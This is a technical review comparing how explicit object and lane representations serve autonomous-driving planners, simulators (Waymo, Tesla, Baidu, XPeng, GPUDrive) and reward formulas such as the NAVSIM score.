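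The benefit depends on how the information reaches the planner. The first design treated signs as one more class on the map. Connecting its predictions to the planner raised the score from 24.3 to 24.9, but the planner without sign labels scored 25.1. The final design, with a separate head for signs and a direct connection to the planner, scored 28.9. Giving the planner too much lane information can also do harm. In an open-loop test with VAD, the collision rate was 0.50% when the planner received every lane link in the scene and 0.23% when it received only the links relevant to the car's own lane.

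The last comparison is with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of objects and lanes instead of camera images. In the ViRA study's navhard results, it scores 56.6, while the best camera planner, Rap*, scores 49.2. A fairly simple planner with perfect knowledge of the scene can therefore beat learned planners that must infer it from images. NAVSIM's scoring may favor PDM-Closed, though, since the score is named after the same "predictive driver model".

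PDM-Closed shows that accurate information about the scene is valuable, but not that a camera-based network should output that information as a list. The network's list would contain errors, while the information given to PDM-Closed has none. Even with perfect information, PDM-Closed scores 89.1 on NAVSIM-v1, well below GGDriver's 94.2, because its rules limit how it can use that information. On navhard, DrivoR with simulated data, lights and signs scores 57.9 using cameras alone, slightly above PDM-Closed.

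## What do explicit objects and lanes offer simulation?

Explicit objects and lanes let engineers simulate traffic without producing images, which takes far less computation than simulating cameras. Engineers can also move one pedestrian or change one traffic light while keeping the rest of the scene the same. A planner gets the full computational savings only if it can drive from the structured scene alone. Pure end-to-end models can get some of the benefit, because engineers can use explicit objects and lanes in the simulator without using them in the car.

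### Why a recording is not enough

The simplest way to test new driving software is to replay the sensor data from an old drive, but this stops working once the software does something the original driver didn't. Suppose the recorded car passed a pedestrian at 10 metres per second, with a van 15 metres behind at the same speed. The new planner brakes for the pedestrian at 4 metres per second squared and stops after 2.5 seconds. The recorded van keeps going and hits the stopped car a quarter of a second later, although a real van driver would probably have braked. The camera images are also wrong, because they show the view from a car that never stopped.

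Traffic in a replay is "completely indifferent to your actions", according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. In some tests, the camera view responds to the car's movements but the other traffic does not. *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, rebuilds 15 real junctions in the CARLA simulator but moves the other traffic along its recorded paths.

Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, measured this effect on its own driving software. According to *Apollo World* (2026), 7.7% of ordinary scenes ended in a collision when other road users repeated their recorded movements, but only 1.1% did when they could react to the car. In a set of recorded traffic conflicts, the share fell from 100% to 6.3%. Most of the collisions in replay therefore seem to have happened only because the other road users could not react. However, Baidu trained its simulated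 road users to avoid collisions, so they may also have braked when the car was at fault.

### Moving boxes on a lane map

An object-level simulator represents traffic as boxes on a map and produces no images. It needs starting positions, a map, and a rule or network that controls each road user. At each step, it gives the planner a list of nearby objects and lanes, and the planner chooses how to steer and accelerate. The simulator then moves every box, checks whether any boxes overlap or cross the edge of the road, and calculates a reward if the planner is learning.

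The calculations are simple. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024), in *GPUDrive*, describe a vehicle model in which each step changes a car's heading by

s(vΔt + ½aΔt²)

where s is the steering command, v the speed, a the acceleration and Δt the length of the step. The part in brackets is the distance travelled. At a steady 10 metres per second, with a step of 0.1 seconds and a steering command of 0.05 radians per metre, the car turns by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. To save more time, the researchers removed redundant points from straight road lines, which reduced the number of points by a factor of 10 to 15.

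Developers usually measure a simulator's speed in agent-steps per second, where one agent-step moves one road user forward by one time step. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) compares several object-level simulators, including its own. The table adds two simulators that produce images. Gigapixel, from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), draws the boxes and lanes as simple pictures from each driver's viewpoint. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a simulator from the Chinese carmaker XPeng that generates realistic video for seven cameras.

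| Simulator | Output | Hardware | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | Objects and lanes | 1 GPU | 1,300,000 |
| PufferDrive | Objects and lanes | 1 GPU | 745,000 |
| Gigaflow | Objects and lanes | 8 GPUs | 530,000 |
| Waymax | Objects and lanes | 1 GPU | 319,000 |
| GPUDrive | Objects and lanes | 1 GPU | 22,000 |
| Gigapixel | Simple drawings | 1 GPU | 50,000 |
| X-World 1.6 | Realistic video, seven cameras | 1 AI accelerator | 0.32 |

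These speeds depend heavily on what the developers count. Kazemkhani and colleagues reported a peak of 2.3 million steps per second for GPUDrive when they included parked cars, and about 200,000 when they counted only road users with a destination. Wu and colleagues measured 22,000 in their own, more realistic setup. The figures for Waymax and Gigaflow come from those simulators' developers. Even so, the slowest object-level simulator in the table is almost 70,000 times as fast as X-World 1.6.

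This speed difference determines which training methods are practical. Rowe and colleagues trained one planner for 25 billion agent-steps. Simulating that many steps would take about nine hours at PufferDrive's speed, but about 2,500 years on one accelerator at X-World's speed. A team that trains in generated video therefore has to start with a planner that already drives fairly well and improve it with far fewer steps.

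Planners trained this way can perform very well, at least in simulation. Wu and colleagues trained theirs by trial and error alone, with no human driving data, and it ranked first on both a standard planning benchmark and a harder one with unusual situations. Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). But that figure comes from *self-play*, in which copies of the same planner drive the other cars, so it is weak evidence of how the planner would cope with human drivers.

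Many hybrids cannot take full advantage of this speed. ChauffeurNet, which plans from a drawn scene, could train in an object-level simulator without camera data. The planner in PARA-Drive needs embeddings, which an object-level simulator cannot provide because it has no images to compute them from. Waymo's planner receives both objects and embeddings, and Waymo has not explained how it supplies the embeddings when it simulates without sensor data. Waymo might train the planner to work without them some of the time, but then the tests would not cover everything the planner uses on the road.

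### Rebuilding real streets

A planner that depends on cameras needs a simulator that produces images. Reconstruction-based simulators make these images from recordings of real drives, usually with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft blobs. The recordings must include images from known camera positions, and often lidar data. A program adjusts the position, size, colour and opacity of each blob until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

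To work out the colour of a pixel, the renderer goes through the blobs along the line of sight from front to back and gives blob i the weight

w_i = α_i ∏_{j<i} (1 − α_j)

where α is the blob's opacity at that point. If the front blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the one behind it 0.5, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The remaining 0.2 comes from whatever is further back.

Explicit objects make such a reconstruction editable. In Baidu's system, tracked boxes separate each vehicle's blobs from those of the street, so engineers can move a van by moving its blobs. For pedestrians, the system also attaches the blobs to a jointed model of a human body so that the arms and legs can move.

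The method fails when the car travels far from the recorded route, because no camera captured the surfaces that would come into view. Elluswamy and Waymo both give this as a reason for using generative networks instead. Standard tests can miss this problem. On ten nuScenes sequences, Baidu's reconstructions matched real images more closely than those of six earlier methods. But the test images were every other frame of each recording, so each was very close to images the system had already used.

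Reconstructed scenes are also slow to render. Gigapixel renders its simple pictures about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM, the benchmark built on Gaussian splatting.

### Steering generated video with a layout

In a generative simulator, a neural network produces the next camera frames from the previous ones and the car's latest action. It has learned from many drives what streets look like, so it can fill in views that no camera recorded. The disadvantages are cost and the risk that the network adds something that doesn't belong in the scene or loses something that does.

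A structured scene gives engineers control over what the network generates. In *Apollo World*, the process works as follows:

1. A traffic model predicts where each road user will be next, taking into account what the car has just done.
2. The simulator draws the road users' boxes, the lane lines, the road boundaries and the crossings as they would appear to each camera and lidar sensor.
3. The generative network uses these drawings as a guide and produces realistic images and lidar readings.
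4. The driving software responds to this data, and the cycle repeats.

Moving a pedestrian's box one metre to the left moves the pedestrian in the drawings for every sensor that covers her. A text prompt controls the weather and lighting separately. When Baidu changed one scene from daytime to heavy rain, night and snow, the surrounding vehicles stayed in the same places.

Traffic lights are harder to control because they take up very few pixels and change suddenly. XPeng's network compresses four video frames into one set of numbers, so averaging the frames could blend a red light with a green one. *X-World 1.6* therefore records the light's colour separately for each frame and applies it only where the light appears in the image.

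### Waymo's and Tesla's simulators

Waymo simulates driving on two levels. A compact world state records the objects, roads and traffic lights, and generative models turn this state into camera and lidar data. In one example Waymo published, all the sensor data was generated from a structured description of a real scene. In principle, Waymo could run most tests on the compact state and generate sensor data only when a test needs it. The company says it drives tens of billions of miles in simulation, but doesn't say how many of those miles include sensor data.

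In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which creates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as images. Engineers can control the simulation through the car's actions, a scene layout or ordinary language. For example, they can revisit a moment when the car gave way and test whether it could have safely gone ahead.

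The model can also generate events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Simulation is most useful for such events, but they are also the hardest to verify, because there may be no real lidar recording of an elephant for comparison. Waymo's announcement contains many videos but no measurements of accuracy. Longer scenes take more computation and are harder to keep stable, so the company also built a more efficient version for large-scale use.

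Tesla's simulator predicts the next video frames from past video and the car's steering and pedal actions. It needs no object labels, since every recording already contains the actions and what happened next. Elluswamy showed a clip of about a minute with eight 5-megapixel views at 36 frames per second, or about 1.4 billion pixels per second of driving. A version that uses less computation runs in real time. He summarized the drawbacks as "you have to spend a lot of money".

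Tesla uses the simulator to check whether new software has fixed old mistakes. In one recorded drive, the car passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog, and the human driver took over. In the simulated version, the newer software gave them more room. The simulation left out a stop sign that was in the original scene, which Elluswamy said was not important in this test. That is reasonable for a test about pedestrians, but the omission would invalidate a test of whether the car stops at the sign. Without a list of what the scene should contain, a person or another program has to notice that something is missing.

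Generated images can still lose anything the layout leaves out. The layouts that guide Baidu's images include lanes, crossings and road users but not signs, so a stop sign could disappear there too. XPeng reduces this risk by also guiding its network with pictures or a reconstruction of the real location. Tesla's simulator predicts raw video, but Elluswamy said engineers can change how a vehicle moves in an existing clip, so precise editing isn't exclusive to companies that build hybrids.

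Tesla's approach has an advantage for details that nobody thought to label. A network that learns directly from video can reproduce a puddle or the movement of a chicken's legs. A layout-guided network can generate these too, but engineers can control them through the layout only if the layout has entries for them.

### How accurate are Apollo World and X-World 1.6?

Baidu's generative network, trained on 55,000 scenes of 30 seconds each, produces data for ten cameras and four lidar sensors. The team assessed the images using *FID*, which compares the statistics of real and generated images and is lower when they are more alike. For the front camera, the fast version scored 9.5, compared with 13.5 for NVIDIA's OmniDreams simulator after further training on Baidu's data. The generated lidar points differed from the real ones by about 0.33 metres on a standard measure of distance between point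 clouds.

These scores measure how realistic the data is, not whether driving software would respond to it as it would to real data. A slightly blurred building and a slightly blurred brake light could affect FID equally but have very different effects on how the car drives. Baidu also connected the simulator to its robotaxi software for complete trips, including four routes from a hotel near Hong Kong airport, but it presents these as illustrations and gives no success rate.

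XPeng measured the effect on driving more directly by comparing the trajectories that a driving model planned from simulated video with those it planned from the corresponding real video. The average distance between their endpoints was 20.9% lower with version 1.6 of the simulator than with version 1.0, and the share of cases with a difference of less than 1 metre rose by 5.6 percentage points. XPeng published only the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how large the remaining error is.

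Reviewers also judged how well the simulator reproduced known driving failures. They rated X-World 1.6 better than the earlier version in 19% of cases, about the same in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. "About the same" could mean equally good or equally bad, so these figures do not show how often the simulator reproduces a failure correctly.

Generating a set of seven images typically takes almost nine seconds when four accelerators run 12 simulations at once. At ten sets per simulated second, each one-minute drive would take about an hour and a half. X-World 1.6 can run for more than 30 simulated seconds, but it may not faithfully restore parts of a scene that have been hidden for a long time.

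### What boxes and lanes leave out

An object-level simulator gives the planner an accurate list of what is nearby, so it cannot reveal perception errors. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes training on such clean data as operating in a "bounding-box world". Engineers can add errors by deleting or moving objects at random, but real errors tend to cluster. If a detector had an independent 1% chance of missing a pedestrian in each frame, the chance of missing her in ten given consecutive frames would be 1 in 10²⁰, but low sun could make a real detector miss her in all ten.

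The simulator also omits anything its data format cannot describe. If the format has no field for a pedestrian's phone, a planner cannot learn in simulation to watch for her to look up from it. Simplified shapes also cause errors. GPUDrive gives all boxes the same height, so its simulated lidar cannot detect objects over a car's bonnet, as a real sensor often can. About 2% of its destinations are unreachable because the data mislabels some openings, such as car park exits, as solid road edges.

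Every closed-loop simulator needs believable road users, however it represents the world. Self-play produces road users with little effort, but *SPACeR* (2025) points out that drivers that learn only from rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. For example, two copies of a planner might learn to speed through a narrow gap by relying on a shared convention that a human driver would not know. Kazemkhani and colleagues describe their trained drivers as extremely aggressive.

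To make their planner less dependent on such conventions, Wu and colleagues varied the vehicles' sizes, handling and rewards. They also added road users that follow simple rules, including pedestrians who cross in unexpected places. This exposes the planner to more varied behaviour, but the variety still depends on what the engineers include.

In Baidu's tests on a set of scenes with many interactions, these choices changed the rate of collisions with the car from 2.1% under the most cautious setting to 3.8% under the default and 15.6% under the most aggressive. The collision rate in a simulation is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers can show that the other road users behave like real ones. *Apollo World* lists this as an unsolved problem, because there is still no reliable way to tell a planner's mistakes from unrealistic behaviour by the simulated traffic.

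### Can a pure model train on boxes too?

Rowe and colleagues trained a pure end-to-end model using a fast simulator. They first trained a small "teacher" planner that reads objects and lanes directly. A larger "student" then drove using only Gigapixel's simple drawings, and learned to copy the trajectories the teacher would have chosen in the same situations. Because the student did the driving during training, it learned to recover from its own mistakes. Finally, they trained the student's encoder to produce the same embeddings for real photographs as for matching drawings, and left the planner unchanged.

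The student was a version of DrivoR, the planner without object or lane labels from the previous section. In HUGSIM's realistic scenes, it scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. A simpler version that proposes only one trajectory improved from 20.7 to 33.2. On navhard, the student scored 50.1, higher than ordinary DrivoR (48.3) but lower than DrivoR with other simulated training data (54.7). In HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, the student scored only 21.6, compared with 32.5 for ordinary DrivoR. Rowe and colleagues found that the student often gave way to aggressive drivers and got stuck, whereas ordinary DrivoR drove fast enough to get past them.

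This weakens the argument that a car must output objects and lanes to benefit from simulation that takes little compute. The student doesn't output them on the road, but its training depended on them, both to create the simulated world and to make drawings that matched the photographs. It also inherited the limits of that world, which contains no debris, unusual obstacles or weather. The teacher's input included pedestrians hidden behind other vehicles, so it sometimes trained the student to react to things that were missing from the student's own input.

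A driving model doesn't need to output a structured scene to drive in a simulation generated from layouts. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a separate program keeps track of the simulated world, a generative network draws it, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo model drives using the resulting images. A company with a pure end-to-end model can get layouts from a separate labelling program, which can be slower and more accurate than anything in the car because it works on recordings. A hybrid is more convenient because it produces scene descriptions as it drives, in the format its planner uses.

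Faster video generation would reduce the hybrid's advantage further. XPeng roughly doubled its simulator's speed through software improvements alone. But even another thousandfold increase would leave it much slower than object-level simulators, so planners that can learn from objects and lanes will probably still be able to practice far more in simulation.

### Do simulated results predict results on the road?

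Some evidence suggests that driving software responds to good synthetic images much as it does to real ones. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested planners in a generative simulator and compared their responses to real camera images and simulated versions of the same images. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99% of frames. The recorded human trajectory also completed all 90 test events in the simulator, so the events were not impossible there. But the comparison of plans used moments from real drives, so it cannot show whether the images remain accurate after a planner has driven the car off the recorded path.

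*Cam2Sim* (2026) compared complete drives by the same driving system on a real road, in an ordinary simulator, and in a simulator with images from Gaussian splatting. The system failed every run in the ordinary simulator. With the Gaussian splatting images, it completed every run and stayed closer to the path it had driven on the real road. Engineers who relied on the ordinary simulator would have blamed the driving system for a fault in the test. The results are preliminary, and they measure whether a system can complete a scenario, not how often it would crash.

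XPeng has also used its simulator to train driving software, and its road testers noticed improvements, but the company reported no measurements from the road. None of these studies compares a collision rate predicted in simulation with the rate later observed on public roads. Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles but still says there is "no substitute" for driving without a human in the car, because real roads reveal situations that simulations may oversimplify.

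## How do explicit objects and lanes help specify a reward?

Explicit objects, lanes and signals let a computer calculate whether a planned path hits someone, leaves the road or runs a red light, even if nobody has ever driven that path. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of millions of attempts, and these checks can supply it. But the objects, lanes and signals only have to be explicit where the reward is calculated, such as in a simulator or in the labels of a recording, so a pure end-to-end model can train on these rewards too.

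### Why copying a driver doesn't penalise a crash

The usual imitation loss measures how far a plan is from the path the human drove. Suppose the human passed 1 metre to the left of a pedestrian. A plan that runs a metre further left, over empty road, gets the same loss as one that runs a metre further right and hits her, because both are 1 metre from the human's path. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldRFT* that this kind of training treats all deviations from the expert equally. The recording doesn't show what would have gone wrong on paths the human didn't take.

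Reinforcement learning scores paths that the human never took. In a common version, the network proposes a group of trajectories for the same scene and a program gives each one a reward r_i. Training then uses the relative score

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight trajectories hit the pedestrian. If a collision earns −1 and anything else earns 0, the average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two collisions get a relative score of −1.73 and the six safe plans get 0.58. Training makes plans like the first two less likely and plans like the other six more likely.

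If all eight plans are safe, every relative score is zero and the network learns nothing from the scene. *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only scenes in which its planner had scored below 90 out of 100, which worked better than using every scene.

The reward program doesn't have to be differentiable, because training uses only the number it outputs, but it does have to be fast. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained on 100 million samples in about six days, or roughly 190 per second, far faster than people could judge them.

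### The NAVSIM score

The scoring rule of the NAVSIM benchmark is a simple example of such a reward. A program plays out a four-second plan in steps of 0.1 seconds and calculates five terms:

| Term | What the program needs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Collision (NC) | Boxes of the car and everything around it | 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
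| Road departure (DAC) | The car's box and the outline of the drivable area | 0 if the car leaves the area, otherwise 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Boxes, speeds and headings | 0 if the car, continuing at the same speed and heading, would soon hit something, otherwise 1 |
| Progress (EP) | The centre line of the route | Distance covered as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely cover, up to 1 |
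| Comfort (C) | The plan alone | 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits, otherwise 0 |

The score for version 1 is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

Penalties for collisions and road departures multiply the whole score, so good progress can't make up for them within a scene. The other three terms have weights of 5, 5 and 2, which come from PDM-Closed and an earlier planning competition. *NAVSIM* reports that equal weights would not have changed the order of the top three entries in its 2024 competition.

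Suppose a plan is safe, stays on the road and is comfortable, but covers only 80% of the possible distance. Its score is (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12 = 11/12, or 0.917. If the car causes a collision with a pedestrian, NC is 0, so the score is also 0.

If the labels omit the pedestrian, the plan that hits her overlaps no box, so NC and TTC are both 1 and the plan keeps its score of 0.917. A plan that brakes for her and covers only 30% of the distance scores (1.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.708, so a planner trained on this scene would learn to prefer hitting her to braking.

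Such gaps are a realistic concern because the underlying dataset has missing object classes and noisy labels. NAVSIM excludes scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. If the other terms are 1, this means the human's progress was below 0.52. The filter would therefore remove a scene in which the driver almost stopped for an unlabelled pedestrian, but not one in which the driver slowed slightly or steered around her.

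### Traffic lights and other additions in version 2

A plan that runs a red light also keeps its 0.917 in version 1, which has no term for traffic lights. Version 2, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, uses

NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC)/16

DDC penalises driving against the direction of traffic, TLC is 0 if the car runs a red light, and LK measures lane keeping. HC and EC replace the single comfort term. The example plan now scores 15/16 (0.938) if the new terms are all 1, and 0 if it runs a red light. To calculate TLC, a program needs to know the colour of the light and which lanes it governs. Linking a light to the wrong lane can therefore distort the reward as badly as omitting a pedestrian.

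Complete labels don't help enforce a rule if the formula has no term for it. Neither version has a term for stop signs or turn restrictions. At the junction in the first section, the outdated route turns right although a sign forbids it. Because the program measures progress along the route, it could reward the illegal turn even if the labels included the sign.

Version 2 also allows for human judgement by ignoring a planner's violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the recorded scene. A car can then briefly enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, a choice like the one in Tesla's puddle example. This filter is crude because a small violation by the human switches off that rule's scoring term for every plan in the scene, including much worse ones. It also requires a recording of a human in the same situation, which doesn't exist once a simulation departs from the original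 drive. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), the benchmark's developers later corrected the filter, so some published version 2 scores aren't comparable.

### Driving models trained on calculated rewards

Yang and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences first trained their planner without human labels for objects or lanes. They then fine-tuned it with the reward from the pedestrian example, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A program checks the distance between the car's box and the other boxes along each planned path.

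On nuScenes, this fine-tuning reduced the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.05% and left the average distance from the human's path almost unchanged, at 0.48 metres instead of 0.47. The NAVSIM-v1 score rose from 87.0 to 87.8. (The larger reduction that Yang and colleagues emphasise, from 0.30% to 0.05%, is a comparison with a different model.)

With a collision penalty alone, a car that never moves gets a perfect reward. Yang and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the planner close to its imitation-trained version. Zhao and colleagues trained a planner with a single front camera on the NAVSIM-v1 score itself. With a similar constraint, training raised the score from 90.3 to 91.9. Without it, the score fell to 84.3, and the collision term fell from 98.6 to 94.7. Training had become unstable; the planner wasn't exploiting the reward, because the reward itself went down.

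Shi and colleagues, at Qualcomm, trained a vision-language-action model in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. At each step the reward is

RC × Πp − P

RC is based on how much of the route the car has completed, and each p is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for a less serious fault. P is a large penalty for faults that also end the drive, such as a collision, a red-light violation or a missed stop sign. The simulator can calculate all this because it controls every vehicle and light. The driving model receives only a camera image, its speed, a text prompt and navigation instructions.

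On 36 long, difficult routes, the driving score rose from 18.4 to 39.9, and the share completed successfully rose from 0% to 25%. Training on only 10 million samples, in smaller batches, instead lowered the original score to 12.7.

Shi and colleagues based their design on SimLingo, a model trained by imitation. Using the same language model, their version did better than SimLingo on Bench2Drive at giving way (69.0% success compared with 53.3%) but worse on tasks involving traffic signs (67.9% compared with 82.5%), although the reward penalised red-light and stop-sign violations. Differences in the initial training may partly explain these results. Even so, a higher overall reward can hide a decline in one skill.

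The Chinese carmaker Xiaomi used a simulator that generates camera images with a neural network but also keeps track of the map, the car's position and the obstacles. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes the reward as a weighted sum of six terms. The progress term is the distance moved forward, up to 5 metres, divided by 5. The road term depends on how many of the car's four corners are inside the drivable area. For a time to collision of t seconds, the reward is

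−max(0, min(1, (3 − t)/1.5))

This term is 0 at 3 seconds or more, −0.5 at 2.25 seconds and −1 at 1.5 seconds or less. The planner therefore starts to lose reward before a collision, whereas Yang and colleagues' reward doesn't penalize near misses. The remaining terms penalize collisions, serious road departures and discomfort. There is no term for red lights, so the reward doesn't directly train the planner to stop at them.

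In 1,000 test scenes, the trained planner had collisions in 4 and the strongest baseline in 12, with almost the same progress. If both planners were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The tests also used the same kind of simulator as the training, which may have favoured the trained planner.

| Model | Source of the objects and lanes in the reward | Measure | Without this training | With it |
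|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldRFT | Boxes for recorded drives | nuScenes collision rate | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| SimWAM | Labels and maps for recorded drives | NAVSIM-v1 score | 90.3 | 91.9 |
| CLEAR | CARLA simulator | Driving score on long routes | 18.4 | 39.9 |
| Xiaomi's planner | Map and obstacles in a generative simulator | Collision rate | 1.2% | 0.4% |

These planners all work from camera images and don't need a structured scene to drive. The boxes and lanes are used by the program that scores their attempts. A company with a pure end-to-end model can therefore use rule-based rewards, as long as it has a simulator or labelled recordings.

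A hybrid is more convenient for scoring real drives, as it is in simulation, because a program can use the car's own list of objects and lanes. A team with a pure model has to label the recordings first. Xiaomi labels its recordings with an automatic cloud system that detects objects, lane boundaries, signs and traffic lights.

Using a separate labelling program adds a step, but the program might find a pedestrian that the hybrid misses. If engineers calculate the reward from the hybrid's own list of objects instead, the reward won't include a penalty for driving too close to that pedestrian.

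### Waymo's Critic

Waymo's Critic grades driving on safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress through turns and comfortable braking. Waymo says explicit objects, their attributes and road elements provide "strong verifiable feedback signals" for the Critic and for reinforcement learning.

Engineers can check the feedback by repeating the calculation. If the Critic lowers the car's score for passing too close to a cyclist, they can measure the gap between the car's box and the cyclist's. This is an advantage over a network that outputs only a score. But repeating the calculation doesn't show whether the boxes were in the right place or whether the required gap was sensible.

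Waymo uses the Critic in two training loops. The first is reinforcement learning in simulation. In the second, the Critic flags poor driving in real drives, and Waymo generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data. Waymo then tests the improved model in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed. The Critic examines millions of miles of real driving every week, so engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases.

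Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". Waymo's design only partly removes this risk, because the Critic and the driving model both come from the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model tends to miss a certain kind of obstacle, both may miss it too. The risk is smaller in simulation than on real roads, because the simulator has a record of every object. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities, which doesn't depend on the model. Neither of the company's accounts gives the reward formula or the Critic's rate of agreement with human reviewers.

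### Does a higher score mean better driving?

A formula can only reward what its designers included, and it also determines how much each fault counts. In NAVSIM-v1, an at-fault collision in one scene out of 100 lowers a planner's score by about 0.95 points on average. An increase of 2.3 percentage points in progress across all scenes raises the score by 5 × 2.3/12, or about 0.96 points. The extra progress therefore roughly offsets the collision, which few people would accept on a real road.

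This helps explain how a planner can outscore a human. A second Xiaomi planner, which reuses features from the company's video-generating network, scores 95.3 on NAVSIM-v1, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. It is worse than the humans at avoiding collisions (99.1 vs. 100), staying on the road (99.0 vs. 100) and keeping a safe time to collision (96.6 vs. 100). Its lead comes entirely from covering more distance, which NAVSIM scores as progress (93.6 vs. 87.5). The humans' safety scores are perfect partly because NAVSIM removes scenes in which the human scored below 0.8.

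The reward also depends on which collisions count. NAVSIM ignores some collisions that it classes as not the car's fault, including certain rear-end collisions, so a planner could learn to brake sharply in front of other vehicles with little penalty. Xiaomi's reward penalises any overlap between the car and an obstacle. In one of its test scenes, the baseline planner waits behind a stopped vehicle until another car hits it from behind, while the trained planner drives around the obstruction. A planner penalised for every collision may learn to avoid being hit in this way, but it may also learn to take risks to avoid other drivers' mistakes.

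A planner that gamed a reward would score better while driving worse. None of the four training studies documents a clear case of this, although their methods wouldn't always reveal it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used the NAVSIM-v1 score for both training and evaluation. Progress rose from 84.0 to 86.5, while the collision term fell from 98.6 to 98.5. Yang and colleagues' results are more reassuring, because training only against collisions also improved progress and road keeping. The strongest hint of gaming is the decline in traffic-sign handling in *CLEAR*, but it doesn't show that the model had found a loophole in the reward.

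Shi and colleagues chose a reward that, when maximized, also gives the best possible result on their benchmark. They acknowledge that it's unclear how to design a good reward when the measure of success has no best possible result. This is a serious limitation for real driving, where people disagree about how to balance caution, progress and comfort.

Some evidence links scores from a good simulator to performance on the road. Xiaomi ranked six versions of its driving model in simulation, and the order largely matched that in real-vehicle tests for two faults, hazardous lane changes (correlation 0.88) and late braking (0.84). Six versions and two faults are too few to show whether the score is a good guide to driving in general.

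### Ratings from people and AI models

One alternative is to ask people which paths are good. In Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, each rated scene has three reference trajectories that people have scored from 0 to 10. The formula, as Zhao and colleagues set it out, compares a new plan with these references after 3 and 5 seconds. For each reference, it gives the plan

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where s is the human rating and d is the distance from the reference, divided by an allowance that depends on speed. It uses the larger of the lengthways and sideways values for d.

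Suppose people rated a reference 9. A plan within the allowance also gets 9, while a plan at d = 1.3 gets about 4.5 and a plan at d = 2 gets 0.9. The program takes the best score at each of the two times and averages them. If the plan doesn't stay within the allowance of any one reference, the program raises any score below 4 to 4.

This method needs no boxes, lanes or signals, so it suits a pure end-to-end model. Raters can also consider things that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a pedestrian looks likely to step out. But the minimum score creates its own loophole. A plan that closely follows a path rated 2 can get a 2, while a plan unlike all the references gets at least 4, even if it leaves the road.

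The ratings also cover only particular moments in recorded drives. If a planner in simulation slows down and the surrounding traffic reacts, the scene no longer matches the one people rated. A program using boxes and lanes can score the new scene immediately.

Zhao and colleagues trained their planner using the ratings as a reward. On the scenes used for this training, its score rose from 7.99 to 8.29, above the human drivers' 8.13. On scenes kept out of the training, it rose only about a quarter as much, from 7.77 to 7.84, so the planner's lead on the training scenes is not reliable evidence that it drives better than people do.

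It is hard to tell which kind of reward agrees best with people. The human-based score agrees with its raters on the three paths they judged, but for any other plan it relies on the distance formula. Cao and colleagues tested NAVSIM's rule-based approach with 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89 between their two-stage score and results in a closed-loop simulator. However, the simulator's score is also rule-based and uses many of the same measures, so the correlation isn't evidence of agreement with human judgement. They also left out the terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because the simulator didn't support them.

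A vision-language model could look at a scene and grade the plan. It could consider details that have no field in an object list, and it would be much cheaper than asking people about every attempt. The monitoring experiment by Yu, Feng and Elbaum offers only indirect evidence of how reliable this might be, because their AI judge compared plans with their stated reasons and didn't grade the driving. If engineers used the best version of that judge as a reward, its false alarms would discourage about a fifth of the safe plans. False alarms were more common when the judge didn't have lane positions, so explicit lanes can be useful even when an AI model does the grading.

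## How can explicit objects and lanes be used to check a plan before the car follows it?

A separate program can compare the planned trajectory with the positions of objects, lanes and lights, and calculate whether the car could still stop in time. If not, the program can brake, adjust the command or hand control to a simpler planner. In simulation, such checks prevent many collisions but make the car slower and more hesitant. A checker that relies on the planner's own list of objects also misses any object the planner failed to list.

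### A planner that drives and a checker that can overrule it

The idea of checking a plan before following it is older than end-to-end driving. In a *Simplex* architecture, a simple controller that engineers have verified runs alongside a more capable one that they haven't. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for driving, in which a vision-language-action model called LMDrive proposes a path and a decision module tests whether the path stays within defined limits. If it doesn't, a cautious rule-based planner takes over for at least a second and returns control once the learned planner is back within the limits.

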